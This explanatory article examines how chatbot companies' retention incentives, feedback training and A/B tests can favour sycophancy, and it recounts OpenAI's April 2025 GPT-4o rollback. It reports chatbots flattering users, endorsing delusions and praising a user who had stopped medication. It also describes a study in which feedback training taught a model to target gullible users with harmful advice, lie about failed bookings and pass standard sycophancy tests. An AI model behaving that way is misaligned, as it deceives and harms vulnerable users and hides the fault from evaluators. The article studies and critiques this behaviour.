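# The trade-off between retaining users and challenging their beliefs in personalised chatbots

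## What does it mean to trade retention against challenging beliefs?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude increasingly adapt to the person they are answering, and the companies that run them want people to come back. Some users hold false beliefs, and a few hold beliefs that seriously harm them. Questioning such a belief may annoy the user enough that they stop using the chatbot, but going along with it to keep them may leave them worse off.

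Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has found a formula that breaks all encryption, and asks what to do next. The chatbot can praise the discovery and draft a letter to a security agency. It can ask whether he could use the formula to read a message that a friend has encrypted with a key he has never seen. Or it can contradict him and explain that no formula can break all encryption, because at least one cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused.

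The praise probably leaves him surer than before, and he has a reason to open the app tomorrow, when the letter needs sending. He might also find it fawning and stop trusting the chatbot. If the chatbot suggests the test with the friend's message, he may run it, see the formula fail, and come back to work out why, or he may never run it and move to a chatbot that asks less of him. Flat contradiction may end his belief in the formula in one evening, or it may persuade him that the chatbot is too limited to follow his work, in which case he leaves still believing in the formula.

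### How a company shapes the reply

The reply he gets depends largely on decisions the company made earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. They train it further on examples of good replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal shapes the resulting chatbot.

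Feedback training is the part of this process that learns from people's ratings and preferences. A user clicks a thumbs-up, and later versions of the model produce more replies of that sort. (OpenAI added a signal of this kind to a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please.)

The company can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic uses both training and a system prompt to shape how its chatbot, Claude, handles sensitive conversations. Users can add their own instructions, within limits the company sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behaviour, treats tone as something a user can shift just by how he writes, and truthfulness as a firmer default that only an explicit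 instruction can override. So the man's excitement may make the replies livelier, but under these rules it should not make them less accurate. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

Before releasing a new version, a company can run an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies people prefer, and patterns of use.

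"Use" covers two quantities, retention and engagement, which often move separately. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as the next day or week. Engagement is how much people use the product while they have it, measured in messages, minutes or sessions. Someone who spends six hours on his formula on Saturday and deletes the app on Sunday adds a lot to engagement and nothing to retention. Someone who asks one question about her accounts every Monday counts towards weekly retention but adds little to engagement. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. That inference is weaker than it looks, because people also return to things that make them feel clever.

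Research on chat logs often measures only engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation within conversations, and it does not show whether the same people were still using the product a month later.

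### Warmth, validation, agreement and sycophancy

Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Validation affirms a person's feelings, views or actions. For example, "Anyone would be frustrated after a week without a reply" validates a feeling without addressing the formula. Agreement endorses a claim, which is fine when the claim is right. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to say what the user wants to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted.

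A reply can be warm and still disagree. A chatbot might tell a man who thinks he has broken encryption, "You've put weeks into this, and I can see why it feels like a breakthrough. It doesn't break encryption, though, and I'd like to show you the step where it goes wrong." Anthropic describes roughly this combination as its aim for Claude, which should talk like a brilliant friend who is frank about a person's situation. A reply can also be cold and sycophantic. "Derivation correct. Further testing unnecessary" has no kind words in it, but it tells the man what he wants to hear. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesises a related pattern, in which sycophancy works by avoiding conflict and appears as hedged, cautious deference.

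Researchers can vary a chatbot's tone separately from whether it changes its position. In the experiment behind *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), participants talked to either a complimentary or a neutral chatbot, and each kind either kept its position or moved towards the participant's. One man whose neutral chatbot moved towards his position saw no problem with an AI adjusting, provided the user had valid arguments. He had a point, since anyone should change their position in response to a good argument.

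In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The reply shifts towards that cue. The shift also makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance because it drops a correction, hides an uncertainty or leaves a doubtful premise unchallenged. A change of position is therefore not enough by itself. In one of their examples, a user says that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply names some strengths and suggests checking the motivation and likely objections before submitting. The other calls the advisor too cautious and advises against spending much more time on the introduction. Both replies are friendly, but only the second is sycophantic,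 because it replaces a real uncertainty with confidence that nothing in the exchange supports.

Three annotators tried the rule on 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had given a cue at all, although that seems easier to judge. Li and colleagues call the trial preliminary, but it suggests that careful people with written guidelines will still disagree on a fair number of cases.

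*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophancy more narrowly, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the reply repeats a false claim and the same model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. This excludes errors caused by ignorance, such as praising the formula because the model cannot follow the mathematics. But the test requires a right answer, and much of what people bring to chatbots has none. It also misses inflated praise, which the same paper treats as a separate behaviour. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work without involving a change of position.

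A reply can contradict the user and still be sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. The reply "No, you did what was right for you" denies her claim but tells her what she hoped to hear. They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the person, her actions and her self-image, whether or not the reply agrees with her explicit claim. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, sort sycophantic replies by whether they go along with a false fact (Sydney is the capital of Australia), a distorted judgement (one failed exam has ruined my future) or an emotion, which they then intensify. The last kind is closest to ordinary kindness. In their example, a chatbot tells a user who is furious with a colleague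 that he is absolutely right to be that angry. Whether this is warranted depends on what the colleague did, and the chatbot has heard only the user's side.

In everyday English, "sycophancy" also implies a motive. Most of the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention insincerity or personal advantage. Du and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no such motive, and that its agreeableness comes from training data, training objectives and design choices. If anyone gains from the flattery, it is the company, and only if flattered users stay.

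### Mistakes, extreme opinions and delusional beliefs

How much a company should worry about leaving a belief unchallenged depends on the belief. Suppose the man tried his formula on a toy cipher from a puzzle book, and when it worked, he assumed it would work on everything. That is an ordinary mistake, and a clear counterexample will probably correct it. Suppose instead he thinks governments should outlaw all encryption. Most people would call this extreme, but it is a view about what ought to happen, and he can defend it with reasons. A chatbot that treated it as a symptom would be wrong and insulting.

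A delusional belief is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence, and that their culture or religion does not explain. When the man's formula fails on ten messages, he concludes that an intelligence agency altered the results, and he treats the failure as evidence for his belief.

In a first message these men can look alike. A delusional belief is marked by how the person holding it responds to contrary evidence, so the difference shows only once someone offers that evidence. If a chatbot only praises, neither the user nor the company gets a chance to see the difference. The praise may also contribute to a delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot build on each other's claims until the user holds a false belief with great confidence. The mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) implies that this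 could happen even to a perfectly rational user.

### Memory, other personalisation and persona

In spring 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the company conceded in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default could not capture every preference. Companies have three levers for fitting the chatbot to the person:

- Memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, so next week's chat may open with the man already on file as the discoverer of the formula.
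- Other personalisation adapts replies to preferences he has stated or to his past behaviour, such as a standing request for encouragement.
- Persona is the character and manner that the chatbot presents, which the company sets or the user picks.

Any of these forms of personalisation could make sycophancy more persuasive. Du and colleagues imagine a user about to put his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. Replying "That's a great idea" would already be harmful, but adding "especially given your expertise in finance" and mentioning his careful attention in earlier chats would give him a reason to believe it. They offer this as a proposition for others to test. Personalisation could presumably also help a chatbot challenge a user's beliefs, since a chatbot with a record of last week's failed test can bring it up.

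### The trade-off as two curves

A company can choose how much its chatbot challenges users, from never questioning anything to questioning every doubtful claim. One curve shows the share of users who return at each level of challenge, and another shows the harm from the false beliefs that remain. The numbers here are made up, and harm is scaled so that a chatbot that never challenges users scores 100.

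| Level of challenge | Users who return within a week | Harm from beliefs left standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100 |
| Light | 64% | 70 |
| Firm | 57% | 40 |
| Relentless | 42% | 45 |

When a chatbot goes from no challenge to light challenge, the company gains users and harm falls, so even a company that cared only about retention would make the change. Going from firm to relentless challenge loses users and increases harm, perhaps because people defend their beliefs harder when a chatbot badgers them, so nobody should want that change. Retention and challenge conflict only between light and firm, where more challenge prevents some harm but drives some users away.

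The harm curve must include the people who leave. A user who quits in anger still holds his belief, so if the company measures only those who remain, driving believers away will look the same as changing their minds. The curves will also differ from person to person. Someone with a passing misconception may welcome a correction that would send someone with a delusional belief to a rival product, and an average over hundreds of millions of users can completely hide the second person's reaction. Personalisation lets a company set a different level of challenge for each user.

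Companies make this choice in practice. Anthropic took older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, had models it released in late 2025 continue them, and counted how often each model corrected course. It reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which it found could feel excessive to users, and says it reduced that tendency in Opus. It interprets the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It gives no figures on whether this led anyone to stop using Haiku, so the test provides evidence about how much a model challenges users but hardly any about the retention curve. Opus 4.5 also did very well on another of Anthropic's sycophancy tests, which is a reason not to take the single scale in the table too literally.

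Theory gives some grounds for expecting a conflict. In the formal model of *Sweet Little Lies* (2026), there is a probability *p* that engaging with a chatbot is the better choice for a user. She engages only if she puts that probability at *x* or higher, so a more sceptical user has a higher *x*. The chatbot's payoff depends only on whether she engages. When *p* is below *x*, she won't engage unless persuaded. The message strategy that maximises engagement always encourages her to engage when that is the better choice, and also does so in a fraction (*p*/(1−*p*)) × ((1−*x*)/*x*) of the cases when it isn't, so she engages with overall probability *p*/*x*.

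With *p* at 0.3 and *x* at 0.6, the chatbot misleads her in about 29% of the cases where she would do better to stay away, and she engages half the time. The paper stresses that she is no worse off on average than if she had never engaged, with an expected payoff of 0.42 either way. That is correct, but never engaging is a low baseline. Under the same assumptions, a fully truthful chatbot would give her 0.54, and she would engage 30% of the time. The extra 20 percentage points of engagement therefore lower her expected payoff by 0.12. The fraction of misleading messages shrinks as *x* rises, so more sceptical users are told the truth more often.

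But this result concerns a single decision to engage, whereas retention depends on what people do after they learn whether the advice was good. Users who notice the chatbot flattering them may not come back, in which case retention would rise with challenge over at least part of the curve. To find the shape of both curves, a company would have to randomly assign users to chatbots that differ only in how readily they challenge, then track who returns and what all of these users, including those who left, come to believe.

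## Why do a company's measurements favour a chatbot that agrees?

Companies already run large randomised tests on chatbot users. The tests that OpenAI and Meta have described record how people rate replies and how much they use the product, but not what they come to believe. A company that uses these measurements to train chatbots and decide which to release can end up with a sycophantic one even if nobody there wants that.

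### What a returning user is worth

A subscriber's total revenue is the monthly price times the number of months she stays. If the same share *c* of subscribers cancels every month, the average stay is 1/*c* months. At a hypothetical price of $20 a month, the average subscriber pays $400 before leaving if 5% cancel each month. If a more agreeable chatbot cuts cancellations to 4%, she pays $500, which is 25% more.

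Advertising brings in money from people who will never subscribe. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear on the free tier and the Go subscription, which account for the vast majority of the chatbot's roughly one billion weekly users, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later gave totals of 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The latest annual rate, from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), is $3 billion in early December, but that followed the Cyber Monday sales, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

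A billion dollars a year from a billion people is about a dollar each, and OpenAI plans to earn far more. In April it told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising by the end of the decade, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports. With today's users, that would be $100 each. Higher advert prices might supply some of it, but the rest has to come from more users, more visits or more adverts per visit.

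Most of the advertising money on ChatGPT now comes from advertisers who pay per click, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026), so extra minutes of use matter less than one might expect. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that about 26% of replies carry an advert, which appears when the user seems to want to buy something (reported third-hand in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*). The man with the encryption formula may therefore earn OpenAI almost nothing during six hours of cryptography. He earns it money if he is still using ChatGPT next month, when he needs a new laptop. OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true of every answer about laptops, the company still gains from whatever kept him using ChatGPT. Anthropic runs no adverts in Claude, but it sells subscriptions,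 so it has the same reason to prevent cancellations.

Investors also pay for users who bring in little or no revenue yet. In spring 2026 OpenAI raised $120 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, and about 60% of its revenue came from consumers, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. Crediting 60% of the valuation to roughly a billion weekly users gives more than $400 each, while adverts were earning about ten cents a year from each. This crude calculation suggests how much of the company's value depends on people still using ChatGPT years from now. The headline figure is the number of weekly users, which longer sessions don't raise.

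Computing costs, however, give companies a reason to prefer shorter chats. A model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so long chats get expensive. If every exchange adds the same amount of text and the company stores nothing between replies, ten exchanges require the model to process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text. A hundred exchanges require 5,050, about 92 times as much for a conversation ten times as long. Companies reduce this cost by storing intermediate results, but some of it remains. Computing is the industry's main expense, and OpenAI recently told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on it through 2030. Subscribers on a flat fee pay no more for long chats, so the most profitable ones use the chatbot just often enough to keep subscribing.

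Flattery can also make users trust a company less. VentureBeat (2025) quotes an X user whose sister had noticed ChatGPT praising her constantly that April and found it hard to trust. One anecdote proves little, but business customers, who supply the other 40% of OpenAI's revenue, have more to lose from a chatbot that approves bad code.

Computing costs and flat fees give a company reason to discourage long conversations, but not sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply can be very short. "Great idea, go for it" takes less computing than an explanation of why the formula fails. Of these pressures, only the loss of users' trust discourages sycophancy, and only when users notice it.

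### Ratings from paid annotators

Training can be the first stage that favours agreement. In the usual method, annotators read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second program, called a reward model or preference model, which gives each reply a score *r*, so that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). They use that score as one of the reward signals when training the chatbot.

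Training a chatbot on scores fitted to annotators' choices can turn their slight preference into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose that when two replies are equally good, annotators pick the more agreeable one 55% of the time. The fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the company generates both replies and keeps the higher-scoring one as a training example, it will keep the agreeable one every time. Real scores are noisier, and companies limit how far this kind of training can move a model, but the training still favours agreement.

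The classic evidence that annotators favour agreement is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic. They found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. They also collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption, and compared correct replies with persuasive replies that endorsed them. Preference models often chose the persuasive false reply, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

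That work describes the models and rating practices of 2023. Companies have since added other training signals, including examples that models generate from written rules of conduct. The work also does not establish how much sycophancy comes from ratings and how much from the human text that base models learn from, which contains plenty of flattery.

Anthropic's preference models may have improved. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard one, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to get a chatbot to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user. For each conversation, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose one that confirmed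 the claim or made the decision. So this preference model did little either to encourage such replies or to prevent them. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

Chatbots built for companionship have a different aim from those built to provide information. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings supplied the main reward. A character that talks someone out of a false belief could be engaging, but it gets no credit for being right. Meta's main measures of reply quality flag false refusals and a preachy tone, which are real faults, but none tracks sycophancy. A character that corrects people may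 well come across as preachy.

### Thumbs and hearts from live users

User ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the company wants to please. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement that Georgetown Law quotes, OpenAI said that the update's changes, including this new signal, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

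An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a truthful reply to the man with the formula scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for the chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward and accuracy makes up the rest, the truthful reply gets the higher reward when *w* is below 0.4. Raising *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 gives the flattering reply the higher reward, even though accuracy still counts for more than half of the total.

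Meta tried something similar on live users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score |
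|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Safety scores fell too. The replies became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart.

Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so training on hearts had the side effect of making the chatbot say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that gave hearts the most weight, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reply can therefore win approval without increasing engagement, since saying goodbye is unlikely to lengthen a conversation.

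Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the trial's 28% increase in hearts is less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, which a correlation cannot show, an increase that small would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. So although the trial is good evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner, it is poor evidence that such training keeps users.

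Training on approval may also affect some users far more than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other models play users who talked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and rated its replies. The conversations started from 128,000 situations covering therapy-like talks, travel and other bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. After each round, they retrained the model on the ratings, using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation.

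When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged people who wanted to return to drugs, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else.

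The chatbot could identify these users from the background text, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Those hints made the task easy, but Williams and colleagues got the same result with users whose descriptions did not mention gullibility. In effect, training had produced a form of personalisation that nobody had asked for. If a company looked only at the average level of challenge, the figure would seem acceptable even though the users who most needed challenging got none.

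Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling instead. Standard sycophancy tests could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original.

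All of these users were programs, and the experimenters had prompted some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn in training if exploitable users exist, but not how many real people would behave like them.

A 2026 Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues supplies some of the missing evidence about real people. They used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for any that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They then ran the classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not arise merely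 because users rate conversations on some subjects more generously than others.

In conversations where the harm seems to have already happened, users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Where the classifier found distorted actions or value judgements, ratings were well below average, and the users had often expressed regret. Some, for instance, had sent a partner a message written by Claude and then said it didn't sound like them. Users have to know that something went wrong to give a thumbs-down for it, and someone who has just acquired a false belief doesn't know.

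The study shows that a company could not rely on thumbs ratings to detect false beliefs, but the evidence has gaps. Most people never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. The study also does not show that Claude had learned to single out susceptible people.

### Which version gets released

A company can choose between finished versions of a chatbot by testing them on live users. Meta typically gave each version in a test 10% of its traffic and compared the results after a week. Nie and colleagues report breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed between August 2024 and April 2025 improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie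 and colleagues do not report whether the more engaging versions also agreed more. A week-long test can show whether people come back, but it is too short to show whether their beliefs become more fixed over months.

Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company looks for them. Consider a hypothetical test with 100,000 users on the current version and 100,000 on a more agreeable one. The agreeable version raises the share of users who return the next day from 40% to 40.5%, but it also raises the rate of some serious harm by a fifth. On the current version, the harm affects 0.07% of users, the same as the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania.

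The standard check divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of users on each version. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

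| Outcome (hypothetical) | Current version | Agreeable version | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 40,000 | 40,500 | 2.3 |
| Users who suffer the harm | 70 | 84 | 1.1 |

Because the gain in retention is statistically significant and the rise in harm is not, a manager who reads the results in the usual way will conclude that the agreeable version keeps more users and does no detectable damage. But across a billion users, the same rise in harm would affect an extra 140,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 620,000 users on each version. It would also need a reliable way to recognise the harm in conversations, whereas its servers record return visits automatically.

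A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat a result as more certain than it is. Han and colleagues used the same formula for hearts, with a million prompts for each version, and treated every prompt as independent. But Meta had assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version, and one enthusiastic user can send hundreds of prompts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula implies. The 28% rise in hearts would probably remain statistically significant after a correction, but the 9.7% rise, with a *p*-value of 0.034, might not.

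### Does A/B testing make sycophancy inevitable?

During the controversy over GPT-4o, Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, wrote that sycophancy was "just the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", VentureBeat reports. He saw the same behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot, so he did not attribute it to one company's mistake.

The pressure towards agreement does not depend on anyone's bad intentions. If a company trains a model on users' approval and chooses between versions by how often users return, small advantages for agreement can add up over many rounds. But the company still decides what its A/B tests measure and which results can block a release.

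At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions. They proposed using the model to block any version that users would like less. Used alone, this rule would probably block a chatbot that challenged people more, but Han and colleagues say it also needs other checks, including one for factual accuracy. The characters that Nie and colleagues describe also had to pass a safety review before release. A company could similarly block the release of any version that fails a test for sycophancy.

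The company would have to design the rule carefully, because "no significant rise in harm" is a weak standard. In the hypothetical test, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 10 fewer cases per 100,000 users to 38 more, so the new version would pass even though harm could have risen by more than half. The company could instead release a version only if the test rules out a rise of more than 10%. But with 100,000 users on each version, even an exact copy of the current chatbot would usually fail.

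Scripted conversations avoid much of this problem because every one of them can include the risky situation. Suppose the company tests each version in 1,000 conversations where a simulated user describes a delusional belief. If the new version endorses the belief in 15% of them and the old version in 10%, the difference has a *z* of about 3.4, and no real person has been exposed to the risk. But the scripts have to resemble the conversations the model was trained on. The standard tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment missed the targeted behaviour because they included no users like those it was aimed at.

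Chatbots do not seem to be growing steadily more sycophantic, as we would expect if companies' measurements always favoured agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend. The need to retain users may itself limit sycophancy, since people in their experiment found a chatbot that was even more sycophantic than the ordinary one less useful and less enjoyable. But this limit still seems to leave chatbots far from neutral. The ordinary chatbot, which was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. First replies are also weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave by its hundredth reply.

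OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company already had a written rule against sycophancy, and some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and neither the rule nor the testers' concerns stopped the release.

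## What did OpenAI do when safety and returning users pulled apart?

Neither of OpenAI's two published accounts of the April 2025 release gives a figure for how many more people came back to the chatbot because of it. The evidence about return visits comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Some spoke with the company's approval. Others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so readers cannot judge whether they had a grievance, but several of them gave the same account of the main points.

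### How OpenAI came to count return visits

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

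OpenAI had already justified at least one release by pointing to what users liked. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in August 2024 the company updated GPT-4o with a version that users tended to prefer in its experiments, though it could not yet explain exactly how the new replies differed.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and repeated its view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. But in spring 2025 OpenAI had little way to tell healthy engagement from unhealthy. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, received a flood of emails from people who probably scored highly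 on daily return and who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

Some OpenAI employees had worried about this years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Staff argued over whether this was too risky or whether adults should be free to do as they liked, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

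### The test that HH won

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and then ran an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. Its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

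OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two versions may be compatible, since OpenAI also says that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a conversation on Slack is not a formal finding. But managers released the model knowing about the fault if testers had named it, and had little to weigh against a clear test result if testers were only vaguely uneasy. According to Georgetown Law, the questions still open in July 2025 included what internal messages reveal about the company's knowledge and who authorised the release.

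OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Its announcement mentioned better handling of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

### The return to GG

Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law also describes a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

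On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Employees called that previous version GG. OpenAI does not use either name in public, but its release notes list a GPT-4o update on 27 March, which fits the Times's description of GG as a late-March release. OpenAI said that the restored version gave "more balanced" replies. GG may have been more balanced than HH, but Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reports that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its release notes list no later change to how GPT-4o converses, so most users were probably still talking to GG or something close to it for more than three months.

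The decision to keep GG is more informative than the decision to drop HH. HH was embarrassing the company, so withdrawing it served both the company's reputation and its users' safety. GG caused no comparable outcry, and an older version would have been worse at coding, so the trade-off was between safety and the model's abilities. The Times does not report whether anyone at OpenAI also worried about losing users.

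### How much HH's win proves

Neither OpenAI nor the Times has published how much more likely users were to return daily with HH. The real difference may have been smaller than the tests showed, because when a company tests several versions and picks the one with the best result, that result is usually due partly to chance.

Suppose OpenAI had tried five equally good versions on 10,000 users each, and that 40% of users would return the next day whichever version they got. The standard error, or typical chance error, in each group's result would be √(0.4 × 0.6/10,000), or about 0.49 percentage points. On average, the highest of the five results would be 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning version would appear to raise next-day return by nearly 0.6 points even though it had no effect. A larger or repeated test would reduce this error, but OpenAI says only that it runs these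 tests on a small number of users.

Even if the advantage was real, it may not have come from flattery. HH also had changes to its memory and problem-solving, and either could have given people a reason to return.

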